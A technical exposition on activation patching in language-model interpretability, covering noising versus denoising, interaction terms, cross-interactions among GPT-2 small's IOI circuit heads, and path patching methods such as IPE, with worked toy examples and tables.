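A head adds its output to a residual stream that already contains everything the earlier layers wrote, and the other heads in its layer add theirs at the same point. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call all of this the head's bypass. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the head's clean and corrupted outputs, $r$ and $r'$ the clean and corrupted values of the bypass, and $\Phi$ the function by which the rest of the model turns the two into an outcome. The four runs are then

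$$
\begin{aligned}
Y(a) &= \Phi(r, h) & Y(a, M(a')) &= \Phi(r, h') \\
Y(a', M(a)) &= \Phi(r', h) & Y(a') &= \Phi(r', h')
\end{aligned}
$$

Denoising changes the head's output while the bypass is corrupted, and noising changes it while the bypass is clean:

$$\mathrm{PIE} = \Phi(r', h) - \Phi(r', h'), \qquad \mathrm{TIE} = \Phi(r, h) - \Phi(r, h') = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$$

The two would be equal if later layers treated $r$ and $h$ separately and added the results. But normalisation, attention and MLP layers all respond nonlinearly to the sum $r + h$, so the effect of changing $h$ generally depends on $r$.

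Choosing a different component doesn't help, because every head and MLP layer has a bypass. For an MLP layer, the bypass is the residual stream that enters the layer. In causal inference terms, the stream that feeds both the component and its bypass is a "recanting witness". Only patching the whole stream at every position leaves no other route, and that amounts to changing the prompt.

Which effect counts as pure depends on which prompt is the starting point, and INT keeps its value if we swap the two prompts. So neither experiment measures the component more cleanly than the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead treat the PIE as the effect that passes through the component alone, and INT as something that noising adds to it.

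### Interaction as curvature

The size of INT has an exact formula. Let $\delta_M = h - h'$ be the change in the component's output and $\delta_B = r - r'$ the change in its bypass. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the outcome as a function of the stream $z = r + h$. In the four runs, $z$ takes four values, which form the corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

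$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram. The reasoning is short. Each indirect effect adds up the slope of $\Psi$ along $\delta_M$, once with the bypass clean and once with it corrupted. Their difference is the amount by which that slope changes as the bypass moves, and the second derivative measures how a slope changes.

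To check this in one dimension, let $\Psi(z) = z^2$, with $h' = r' = 0$, $h = 2$ and $r = 3$. The four outcomes are 25, 4, 9 and 0, so INT is $25 - 4 - 9 + 0 = 12$. The formula gives the same value, since the second derivative of $z^2$ is 2 and $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$. If instead $\Psi(z) = 5z$, the outcomes are 25, 10, 15 and 0, and INT is zero.

The formula also gives an upper bound:

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max_z \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

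where the maximum is over the parallelogram. INT therefore vanishes if the change of prompt leaves the component or the bypass unaffected. It also vanishes, however large both changes are, if the rest of the model is affine over that region (linear apart from a constant). More generally, it is enough that the effects of the two changes add. A bound can't tell us how large INT usually is, so Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured it. They moved the patched activation of six IOI heads gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, and INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. It was negative for the name mover L9H9 and positive for the S-inhibition head L8H6.

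When two prompts are nearly identical, $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are both small, and their product is even smaller. This is why Vig and colleagues saw little interaction on Winobias, where the prompts differ by one pronoun.

Affine behaviour also explains why many models built with Tracr show almost no interaction. Tracr compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly what the model computes and can use it to test methods for finding circuits. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs and found that in 99 of them, INT was below $10^{-5}$ for every mediator and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. So a patch can produce an interaction only if some operation combines the patched variable with another one that the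 corruption also changes, for example by comparing two counts. Even in the other 30 programs, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where the patch had any effect. A method that finds the right circuit in these models has therefore barely been tested on interaction.

### Two rankings of the same heads

If INT were small everywhere, noising and denoising would rank a model's heads in the same order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, and 0.919 for IOI with the names swapped. It fell to 0.603 on a gender-bias task, 0.509 for IOI with three unrelated names, and 0.513 on Greater-Than, where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to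 the year 17" with a later year.

In some larger models, the last two correlations were lower still. GPT-2 medium had a correlation of only 0.15 on IOI, and GPT-2 XL had one of only 0.10 on Greater-Than. These figures need caution because a rank correlation gives the order of unimportant heads as much weight as the order of important ones. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, most of which probably have almost no effect on a given task, so tiny differences can change their order.

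In GPT-2 small, however, the disagreement extends to the most important heads. The table gives averages over 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a prompt that has three unrelated names. Heads are ranked from 1 (most helpful) to 144.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | TIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
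| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 restores more of the answer than any other head when it is the only clean one, but noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Noising L9H6, one of the three name movers that copy the answer, raises the logit difference, so the noising ranking puts it next to the negative name movers. Someone with only that ranking would conclude that L9H6 works against the answer.

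Noising also ranks backup heads too low. The four that behave most like name movers rank between 4 and 12 by PIE (denoising), but between 15 and 128 by TIE (noising). Denoising misses most of the heads that work earlier in the circuit. All nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads are in the top 26 by TIE, but only L5H5 is by PIE.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the near-zero PIEs to the corrupted prompt, which has no repeated name for these heads' signals to act on. Another reason is that the outcome compares "Mary" with "John", and neither name occurs in the corrupted prompt. An early head's clean output can at most redirect the name movers' attention, and they can still copy only Alice, Bob or Carol. A name mover's clean output, however, already contains "Mary". So a head with a PIE of zero here may still be important for the task.

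All these figures are averages, and the effects vary widely across individual prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### AND, OR and addition

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the gap between noising and denoising. Suppose a later component combines the outputs of two components, $A$ and $B$, and each output is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted.

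| $A$ | $B$ | $A$ AND $B$ | $A$ OR $B$ | $A + B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row and denoising from the bottom row, which gives these effects:

| | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising $A$ alone (TIE) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising $A$ alone (PIE) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| INT of $A$ | +1 | −1 | 0 |
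| Noising $A$ and $B$ together | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, while denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate but neither input of an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of name movers and their backups as an OR gate, which fits the negative INT of these heads. The early heads of the IOI circuit, with a PIE near zero and a positive INT, look like inputs to an AND gate. L10H7 doesn't fit this picture, because it also has a positive INT but lowers the logit difference whichever way one measures its effect.

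In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the idea to label the connections of a circuit. They ran each search method twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and kept the same number of connections both times. They labelled connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. To test the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output distribution changed. The results were as expected from the labels. For AND gates, removing one connection had about the same effect as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

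They also found that the inputs of an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, while those of an AND gate tended to come from heads with different functions. But the labels partly reflect the method. If one of the two circuits has more connections than the other, some ADDER connections get the wrong label. The proportions of the three gates also varied with the search method, so a count of AND and OR gates in GPT-2 small is weak evidence about the model itself.

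### Two or more components at once

Circuit studies usually score components one at a time and then ablate them as a group. Let $Y(\{A\})$ be the outcome of a clean run in which only $A$ has its corrupted activation, $Y(\{A, B\})$ the outcome when both do, and $Y(\varnothing)$ the clean outcome. For two components, the theorem of Vaidvanathan and colleagues is

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{A,B\}) = \mathrm{TIE}(A) + \mathrm{TIE}(B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A,B)$$

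$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\varnothing)$$

The last term, the cross-interaction, is the change in $B$'s noising effect once $A$ is noised. In the gate example, it has the opposite sign to INT. For the AND gate, the separate effects sum to 2 and the joint effect is 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. For the OR gate, the separate effects are both 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the cross-interaction is +1.

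With more than two components, the theorem adds one such term for every subset of two or more, which is about 67 million terms for a circuit of 26 heads. Researchers can still get their total by subtraction. In the figures that Vaidvanathan and colleagues give for each IOI head, the 26 PIEs sum to 3.51 and the 26 INTs to 2.15, so the effects of noising each head separately sum to 5.66. Noising all 26 heads together has an effect of 4.75, which leaves −0.91 for all the cross-interactions combined. Some of these interactions may be much larger than their total but largely cancel because they have opposite signs.

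Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute cross-interactions to nonlinearities that the patched components share, but a chain of components also has a cross-interaction in a linear model. Suppose that $A$ writes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, that $B$ copies whatever $A$ writes, and that the outcome is $A + B$. Noising $A$ lowers the outcome by 2, because $B$ loses its input too. Noising $B$ lowers it by 1, and noising both lowers it by 2. The cross-interaction is $2 - 2 - 1 = -1$, although INT is zero for each component. The effect of $A$ already includes what passes through $B$, so adding the two effects counts that part twice. A negative cross-interaction may therefore show only that one component feeds another.

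### Removing 144 heads costs less than removing 26

Knocking out the whole IOI circuit gives the clearest evidence of cross-interaction. Noising the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 (95% confidence interval ±0.14), while noising all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68 (±0.15). On 860 of the 1,000 prompts, noising every head lowered the logit difference less than noising the circuit heads alone.

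3.68 is the total effect of changing the prompt, because only attention heads move information between positions and the last token is the same in both prompts. Once every head has its corrupted output at every position, the model's state at the last token is exactly what it would be on the corrupted prompt. Corrupting the circuit heads alone therefore lowers the margin by 4.75 logits, 1.07 more than changing the whole prompt does. GPT-2 small's usual margin on IOI is about 3.6 logits, so a drop of 4.75 puts "John" ahead of "Mary" by about one.

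The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. When the circuit is intact, noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so on balance they help. When the circuit is already noised, noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so in that state they push the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is $-1.08 - 1.44 = -2.52$. How much these 118 heads contribute to the task therefore depends on the state of the circuit, even with the same prompts and the same replacement activations.

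### What pairs of heads reveal

Cross-interactions between smaller groups show which components depend on each other, while INT only measures a head's interaction with everything else at once. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head had a negative cross-interaction, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads read information that the earlier heads write.

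The backup heads were less predictable. Noising the three name movers changed the effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 by at most 0.02 logits, even though these are three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers and their negative INT suggests that they stand in for them. L10H2 behaved like a true backup, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31, although its INT is only −0.07. The largest change was in L11H2, whose effect went from −0.36 logits while the name movers worked to +0.24 once they were noised.

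Gong and colleagues measured the pairwise interactions in the same circuit and found strong ones between name movers and backup heads. They replaced activations with zeros, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced them with activations from a prompt with other names. This difference may explain why some backups seem more independent in one study than in the other.

A positive cross-interaction suggests a backup when a head is helpful, but when a head is harmful, it means that removing the other head reduces the harm. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover had a positive value. For example, removing L8H6 changed the effect of L10H7 from −1.25 to −0.62. Negative name movers write against the name they attend to, so they do less harm when the S-inhibition heads no longer steer attention towards Mary.

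The MLP layers show the same mixture on the Greater-Than task. Earlier work had described the first few MLP layers of GPT-2 small as a chain, in which most layers rely on the ones before. The negative cross-interactions of layer 0 with layers 1, 2 and 3 fit that description. But ablating layer 1 alone removed 0.374 logits and ablating layer 2 alone removed 0.517, while ablating both removed 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This means that each layer partly makes up for the loss of the other, which single ablations could not have revealed.

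The names for these patterns vary between papers. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a model trained on biological data, compared the effect of ablating features together with the sum of their separate effects. Ablating pairs did about 74% of the damage predicted by the sum, and ablating triplets from the same pathway did about 59%. The paper calls this redundancy and concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once. This doesn't follow, because an AND gate produces the same pattern. Removing either input breaks the gate, so removing both does less damage than the sum. Backups produce the opposite pattern, with joint damage greater than the sum.

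### Missed causes and broken chains

Philosophers knew about these problems long before neural networks. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that patching relies on a counterfactual theory of causation, in which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. The theory has trouble with overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither of them broke it. In a network, two neurons may each be enough to drive a later neuron close to its maximum. Ablating one changes little, so a search that tests one component at a time discards both.

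In preemption, a related case, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, which is easier to detect than simultaneous overdetermination because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see what takes over. With simultaneous overdetermination, the researcher has no such component to start from, though Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When several components push in the same direction, their effects usually add to some extent, so each has a measurable effect.

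Partial redundancy is enough to make circuits unstable. Chen and colleagues describe a greedy search on an OR gate. Noising $A$ changes nothing, so the search removes it permanently. Noising $B$ then makes the outcome collapse, because $A$ is already gone, so the search keeps $B$. In the reverse order, it would keep $A$. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found such order dependence in ACDC, a widely used algorithm that works backwards from the output and removes connections that seem not to matter. With the settings and layer order fixed, changing only the order of heads within each layer produced substantially different circuits.

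Mueller's other problem is that effects are not always transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking, but the boulder did not cause the hiker's survival. Likewise, a head $A$ may strongly affect $B$, and $B$ the output, while $A$ has almost no effect on the output because it also triggers something that offsets its effect through $B$. A circuit diagram with arrows from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to the output is therefore not enough to show that $A$ matters for the answer.

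Multiplying effects along a chain is even riskier when the effects are averages. In *Identification and Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Causal Mechanisms*, Imai and Yamamoto (2012) give an invented population in which a treatment raises a mediator by 0.2 on average and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2 on average. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of +0.04, but the true average indirect effect is −0.2, because the mediator tends to rise in the people it harms. They attribute the failure to interaction between treatment and mediator, but in their table the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment once the mediator is fixed, so variation between individuals is enough to cause it. Prompts can vary in the same way, so the average effect of one head on another, multiplied by the second head's average effect on the answer, may even have the wrong sign.

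Requiring every component to affect the output can also exclude components that help explain the model's behaviour. An earlier analysis of Pythia-70M had found a feature in layer 3 that continues number sequences, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller instead measured effects on that feature's activation and found a chain of earlier features. Those in the first layer detected particular numbers, later ones detected lists of numbers, and still later ones detected increasing sequences. These features explain how the model recognises a sequence, but their effects on the final answer were too weak for the original search to find. The new circuit also contained features for citations, which may have reflected the choice of texts more than the mechanism.

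Such paradoxes concern causes that either operate or don't. Mueller argues that they still apply to circuit studies, even though patching measures effects by degree, because these studies discard whatever falls below a set threshold and so end up making a yes-or-no judgement.

### Dealing with interaction

One remedy is to divide the interaction among the components so that their scores add up. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by averaging a component's effect over every order in which one could noise the components. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses it to divide credit among attention heads for the predictions of a separate classifier. For patching, with $v(S) = Y(\varnothing) - Y(S)$ as the cost of noising a set $S$, the score of component $k$ is

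$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{m!} \sum_{\pi} \big[\, v(P_k^\pi \cup \{k\}) - v(P_k^\pi) \,\big]$$

where $m$ is the number of components, $\pi$ runs over all orders, and $P_k^\pi$ is the set of components that come before $k$. With two components, each score is the component's noising effect plus half the cross-interaction. The two MLP layers from the Greater-Than example would get $0.374 + 0.108 = 0.482$ and $0.517 + 0.108 = 0.625$, which add up to the joint effect of 1.107.

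These scores are useful for dividing a total, but they hide the structure that produces it. An input of an AND gate and an input of an OR gate both score one half, although removing the AND input breaks the computation and removing the OR input changes nothing. Computing the scores also takes many runs, because 144 heads have far too many orders to test and even one sampled order takes 144 runs per prompt.

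Testing combinations of components directly preserves the structure of their interactions. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) did this for ten IOI heads, which have only 1,024 subsets, in about 21 minutes on one processor. Pairs of heads with the same role were mostly redundant, while the pair from the earliest part of the circuit mostly worked together. All 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, which is still manageable for a model this small. But they have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, which is far too many to test. Testing only pairs can miss interactions, however. If three heads can each produce the answer alone, noising any two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise cross-interaction is zero.

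Researchers can reduce the number of runs if they assume that only a few combinations matter. They then ablate many components at once in chosen patterns and fit a model with a term for each component and each pair. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tests this approach on an artificial system of 64 components, one pair of which has an effect only when both change. Methods that score components one at a time can't recover such a pair, however well calibrated they are. This test shows that the approach can work in principle, but real transformers may have too many interactions for the assumption to hold.

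Another option, which takes less compute, is to run both noising and denoising and count a component if either experiment finds it. Mueller recommends this, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. Chen and colleagues compared circuits built this way with circuits of the same size built by noising alone. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more, so they had captured more of the mechanism. When the circuits had to perform the task on their own, the two kinds did about equally well, as expected if noising alone had already found one input of each OR gate.

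Vaidvanathan and colleagues propose reporting INT as a finding instead of eliminating it. This seems the best default when a study uses pairs of prompts, because noising and denoising together already provide all four outcomes, and a large INT indicates that a head's importance depends on the prompt and on other heads. Joint ablations are still needed, however. INT was easy to interpret in the IOI circuit because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads by function, partly by knocking out whole groups. Looking only for strongly negative INT would turn up L10H10, which proved largely independent of the name movers, and miss L10H2, which backs them up.

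## Effects along chosen paths

A head can influence the answer through many later components, and patching its output affects all of those routes at once. Joint ablations can reveal that two heads depend on each other, but they don't show which one feeds the other or what lies between them. To find out, researchers patch the connections between components, letting a change travel along some and blocking it on the rest.

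### The path-specific effect

Pearl defined this kind of effect in the same 2001 paper as his natural direct and indirect effects. His example has two mediators, $Z$ and $W$. The cause $x$ affects both, $Z$ also affects $W$, and both affect the outcome:

$$Z = f_Z(x), \qquad W = f_W(x, Z), \qquad Y = f_Y(Z, W)$$

Suppose we want the effect along the path $x \to Z \to W \to Y$. We can't hold $Z$ or $W$ constant, because both must change for the effect to arrive. Pearl instead fixes the inputs that lie off the path. $Z$ responds to the clean prompt, $W$ reads this clean $Z$ together with the corrupted prompt, and $Y$ reads the resulting $W$ together with the corrupted $Z$:

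$$\mathrm{PSE} = f_Y\big(f_Z(a'),\; f_W(a', f_Z(a))\big) - Y(a')$$

For example, let $Z = x$, $W = x + 2Z$ and $Y = Z + W$, with $x = 1$ for the clean prompt and $x = 0$ for the corrupted one. Along the chosen path, $x \to Z \to W \to Y$, $W$ becomes $0 + 2 = 2$ and $Y$ becomes $0 + 2 = 2$, so the effect is 2. The two shorter paths, $x \to Z \to Y$ and $x \to W \to Y$, each have an effect of 1. The three effects add up to the total effect of 4 only because this model is linear.

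*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) describes the same idea as blocking connections. A blocked connection keeps transmitting the value it would have had if the input had not changed. The pure direct effect is the effect that remains when every connection is blocked except the one running straight from cause to outcome, and the pure indirect effect is what remains when only that connection is blocked.

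### Path patching from one head to another

Wang and colleagues brought the idea to transformers as path patching, the method they used to find the IOI circuit. It requires considering an attention head's inputs separately. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector at the position where it writes with a key vector at each position it can read from, and it uses those weights to gather value vectors from those positions. An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values.

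Take the S-inhibition head L8H6 as the sender and the query of the name mover L9H9 at END as the receiver. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt $a'$ and save the output of L8H6.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt $a$, save the outputs of all heads, and record $Y(a)$.
3. Run the model on $a$ again. Give L8H6 its corrupted output and force every other head to its saved clean output, but let the MLP layers and normalisations recompute. Save the query that L9H9 would now form.
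4. Run the model on $a$ once more, changing nothing except the query of L9H9, which takes the value saved in step 3. Let everything after it recompute, and read off the logit difference.

The drop from $Y(a)$ is the effect of the path. L8H6 has its clean output in the last run, so its corrupted output reaches the answer only through this one query. In step 3, all attention heads except the sender have fixed outputs, so they can't carry the change to another position. The sender must therefore write at the position where the receiver reads.

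Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. When they took the queries of the name movers as receivers, four heads stood out, which they named the S-inhibition heads. Patching all four into those queries at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This result is much more specific than that of noising L8H6, which shows only that the answer depends on that head in some way.

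A sender can have opposite effects through different inputs of the same receivers. The duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 each affect the answer through both the values and the keys of the S-inhibition heads, but the two effects have opposite signs. Noising either head as a whole measures only the net effect.

### What counts as direct

Wang and colleagues call the effect of such a path direct, meaning that the path passes through no other attention head, though it may pass through MLP layers. Between L8H6 and L9H9, for example, is the MLP of layer 8, which is recomputed in step 3. An arrow between two heads in the IOI circuit can therefore include the effects of the MLP layers between them.

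The same applies when the receiver is the final residual stream. Path patching then gives a head's direct effect on the logits, but this is not the component direct effect defined earlier, which holds the MLP layers fixed too. In the example where noising $M$ lowered the logit difference by 0.4, $M$'s own contribution fell by 1.0, a later head made up for 0.4 and a later MLP layer for 0.2. If the MLP layer responds to $M$ itself, there are three possible answers:

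| What the experimenter holds at its clean value | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| All later heads and MLP layers | −1.0 |
| Later heads only, as in Wang and colleagues' method | −0.8 |
| Nothing | −0.4 |

If the MLP layer responds only to the later head, the second figure is also −1.0, because that head never changes. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often erase part of what heads write, so the choice could noticeably change the result.

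*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) made the MLP layers explicit steps on the path. To measure the effect of layer 10's attention through MLP 10, they patched two paths together. One runs from the attention layer through MLP 10 to the logits, and the other also passes through MLP 11. Wang and colleagues' method would have counted both as part of the attention layer's direct effect. A direct effect in a path-patching paper is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenter froze.

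### Mediation or amplification

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for telling apart two structures that ordinary patching can confuse. In mediation, $A$ affects the output only through $B$. In amplification, $A$ affects the output directly, and $B$ reads from $A$ and boosts its signal. The following pair of toy models shows how completely the two can coincide. Let $A$ and a third component $E$ write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

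$$\text{Mediation: } B = 2A,\; Y = B + E \qquad\qquad \text{Amplification: } B = A + E,\; Y = A + B$$

| Experiment | $Y$ under mediation | $Y$ under amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 3 | 3 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Noise $A$ | 1 | 1 |
| Noise $B$ | 1 | 1 |
| Noise $E$ | 2 | 2 |
| Denoise $A$ | 2 | 2 |
| Denoise $B$ | 2 | 2 |
| Denoise $E$ | 1 | 1 |
| Noise only the connection from $A$ to the output | 3 | 2 |
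| Noise only the connection from $A$ to $B$ | 1 | 2 |

All six single-component experiments give the same result in both models, but the last two rows differ. Under mediation, the connection from $A$ to the output carries none of the effect, and the one from $A$ to $B$ carries the whole effect of 2. Under amplification, each connection carries 1. Noising $A$ and $B$ together would also distinguish the models, since it leaves $Y$ at 1 under mediation and 0 under amplification, but it wouldn't show how much of the effect each connection carries.

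The direction of patching still matters. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example, denoising two connections, from "Nobel" to the early head and from "Peace" to the later neuron, is enough to restore the answer, because the head then passes its restored output to the neuron. When noising everything else, the experimenter has to leave three connections clean, because the one from the head to the neuron would otherwise be noised too.

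### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender and receiver to any set of paths from input to output. Their running example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times in this formula, once for each way of passing through or skipping the two layers. Giving each occurrence its own label turns the network into a function of four inputs:

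$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four inputs are the same, this is the original network. To corrupt only the path through both layers, an experimenter sets $x_3$ to the corrupted input and leaves the other three clean. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use this method to test hypotheses about which paths matter for a behaviour. A researcher corrupts all the other paths, and if the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

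They applied the test to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, in a small model with two attention layers of eight heads. The usual explanation is that one head copies information about the previous token, and an induction head uses it to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% means the same loss as the original model on every token and 0% means a loss no better than if the two induction heads didn't matter. The usual explanation scored 28.2%. The score rose to 48.6% when they also let the induction heads read the relevant tokens through other first-layer heads, and to 55.2% when the match could use the last three tokens instead of one.

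Investigating the rest of the gap showed that one of the heads, L1H5, also raised the probability of names and other words that had occurred before, whatever preceded them. After Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added the paths for this behaviour, the hypothesis scored 73.5%. Keeping more paths clean tends to raise the score anyway, since keeping all of them gives 100% by definition. The low first score is more useful because it showed that a textbook account of a two-layer model had left out most of what its induction heads do.

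### Too many paths, and the connections they share

A real model has too many paths to test each one. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, and a path can pass through or skip each of these 24 blocks, which gives $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, paths. If the 12 heads of an attention layer count separately, a path has 13 options at each attention layer, and the total is $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, before counting token positions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead test a whole set of paths in one experiment. They use the same corrupted prompt on every path outside the set, so they can calculate shared intermediate results once and reuse them.

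Circuit searches usually test single connections, or edges, rather than whole paths. There are far fewer edges than paths, and a gradient can approximate their effects. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes attribution patching, which replaces a separate run for every patch with a linear estimate that takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching applies the same estimate to connections. However, a linear estimate at a single point misses interactions between patches, so its scores may be additive even when the true effects aren't.

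Patching an edge changes every path that contains it. In the 24-block count, the edge from the MLP of layer 0 to the MLP of layer 1 belongs to about 2.1 million ($2^{21}$) paths. An edge's score therefore includes all the effects of the change through later layers, so a high score doesn't show that any particular path through the edge matters.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, short for Isolating Path Effects, try to correct this. They follow one path from the input embedding to the logits and carry along only the change that this path transmits. For a path $a \to b \to c \to d$ that ends at the logits $d$, let $x_b$ be the original input of component $b$ and $f_b$ the function it computes, and likewise for the others. With $x'_a$ as the corrupted input, the changes are

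$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta m_a &= f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a) \\
\Delta m_b &= f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b) \\
\Delta m_c &= f_c(x_c + \Delta m_b) - f_c(x_c)
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding $\Delta m_c$ to the final residual stream gives the new logits. No component off the path receives a changed input. A second version sets $\Delta m_a = -f_a(x_a)$, which removes the path instead of corrupting it.

The search for paths starts at the logits and works backwards, extending a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a full path never matters more than the partial path it extends, which need not be true. If a late head receives +1 along one path and −1 along another, its combined effect may be zero, and the search would discard both paths.

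On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit and 47.6% of its connections. These figures are hard to judge alone, because a search that returned the whole model would recover 100% of both. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark gives a better comparison. The table shows how far the behaviour of each method's circuits is from the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match. The edge methods use corrupted activations.

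| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPE, corrupting paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| IPE, removing paths | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

IPE matches edge patching on GPT-2 small but does worse on Qwen2.5, where a gradient approximation beats both by a wide margin. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in the larger model. The benchmark also scores edges rather than paths, so they had to score each edge by summing the scores of the paths that contain it. Summing discards the information about individual paths that IPE isolates, so the result doesn't show whether isolating paths gives a better explanation. But it gives no reason yet to prefer IPE for finding circuits.

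### Credit for a path depends on the order

Isolating a path removes contributions from other routes, but the effect of the path still depends on what those routes are doing. Take the two-layer network above with $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, and let $x$ be 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. The clean output is $9 + 2 + 1 = 12$. Two paths lead into $f_1$, one straight from the input and the other through $f_0$:

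| Straight path into $f_1$ | Path through $f_0$ into $f_1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 12 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 7 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 4 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 3 |

If the straight path is corrupted first, the output falls from 12 to 7, and corrupting the path through $f_0$ then lowers it to 3. The straight path gets credit for 5 and the path through $f_0$ for 4. In the reverse order, the output falls from 12 to 4 to 3, so the path through $f_0$ gets 8 and the straight path gets 1. The total is 9 in both cases, but which path matters more depends on the order.

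IPE corrupts each path while all the others are clean, so it would score these paths at 5 and 8. The scores no longer depend on an order, but they add up to 13. This is the same kind of interaction as the earlier one between components, except that it is between two routes into the same component.

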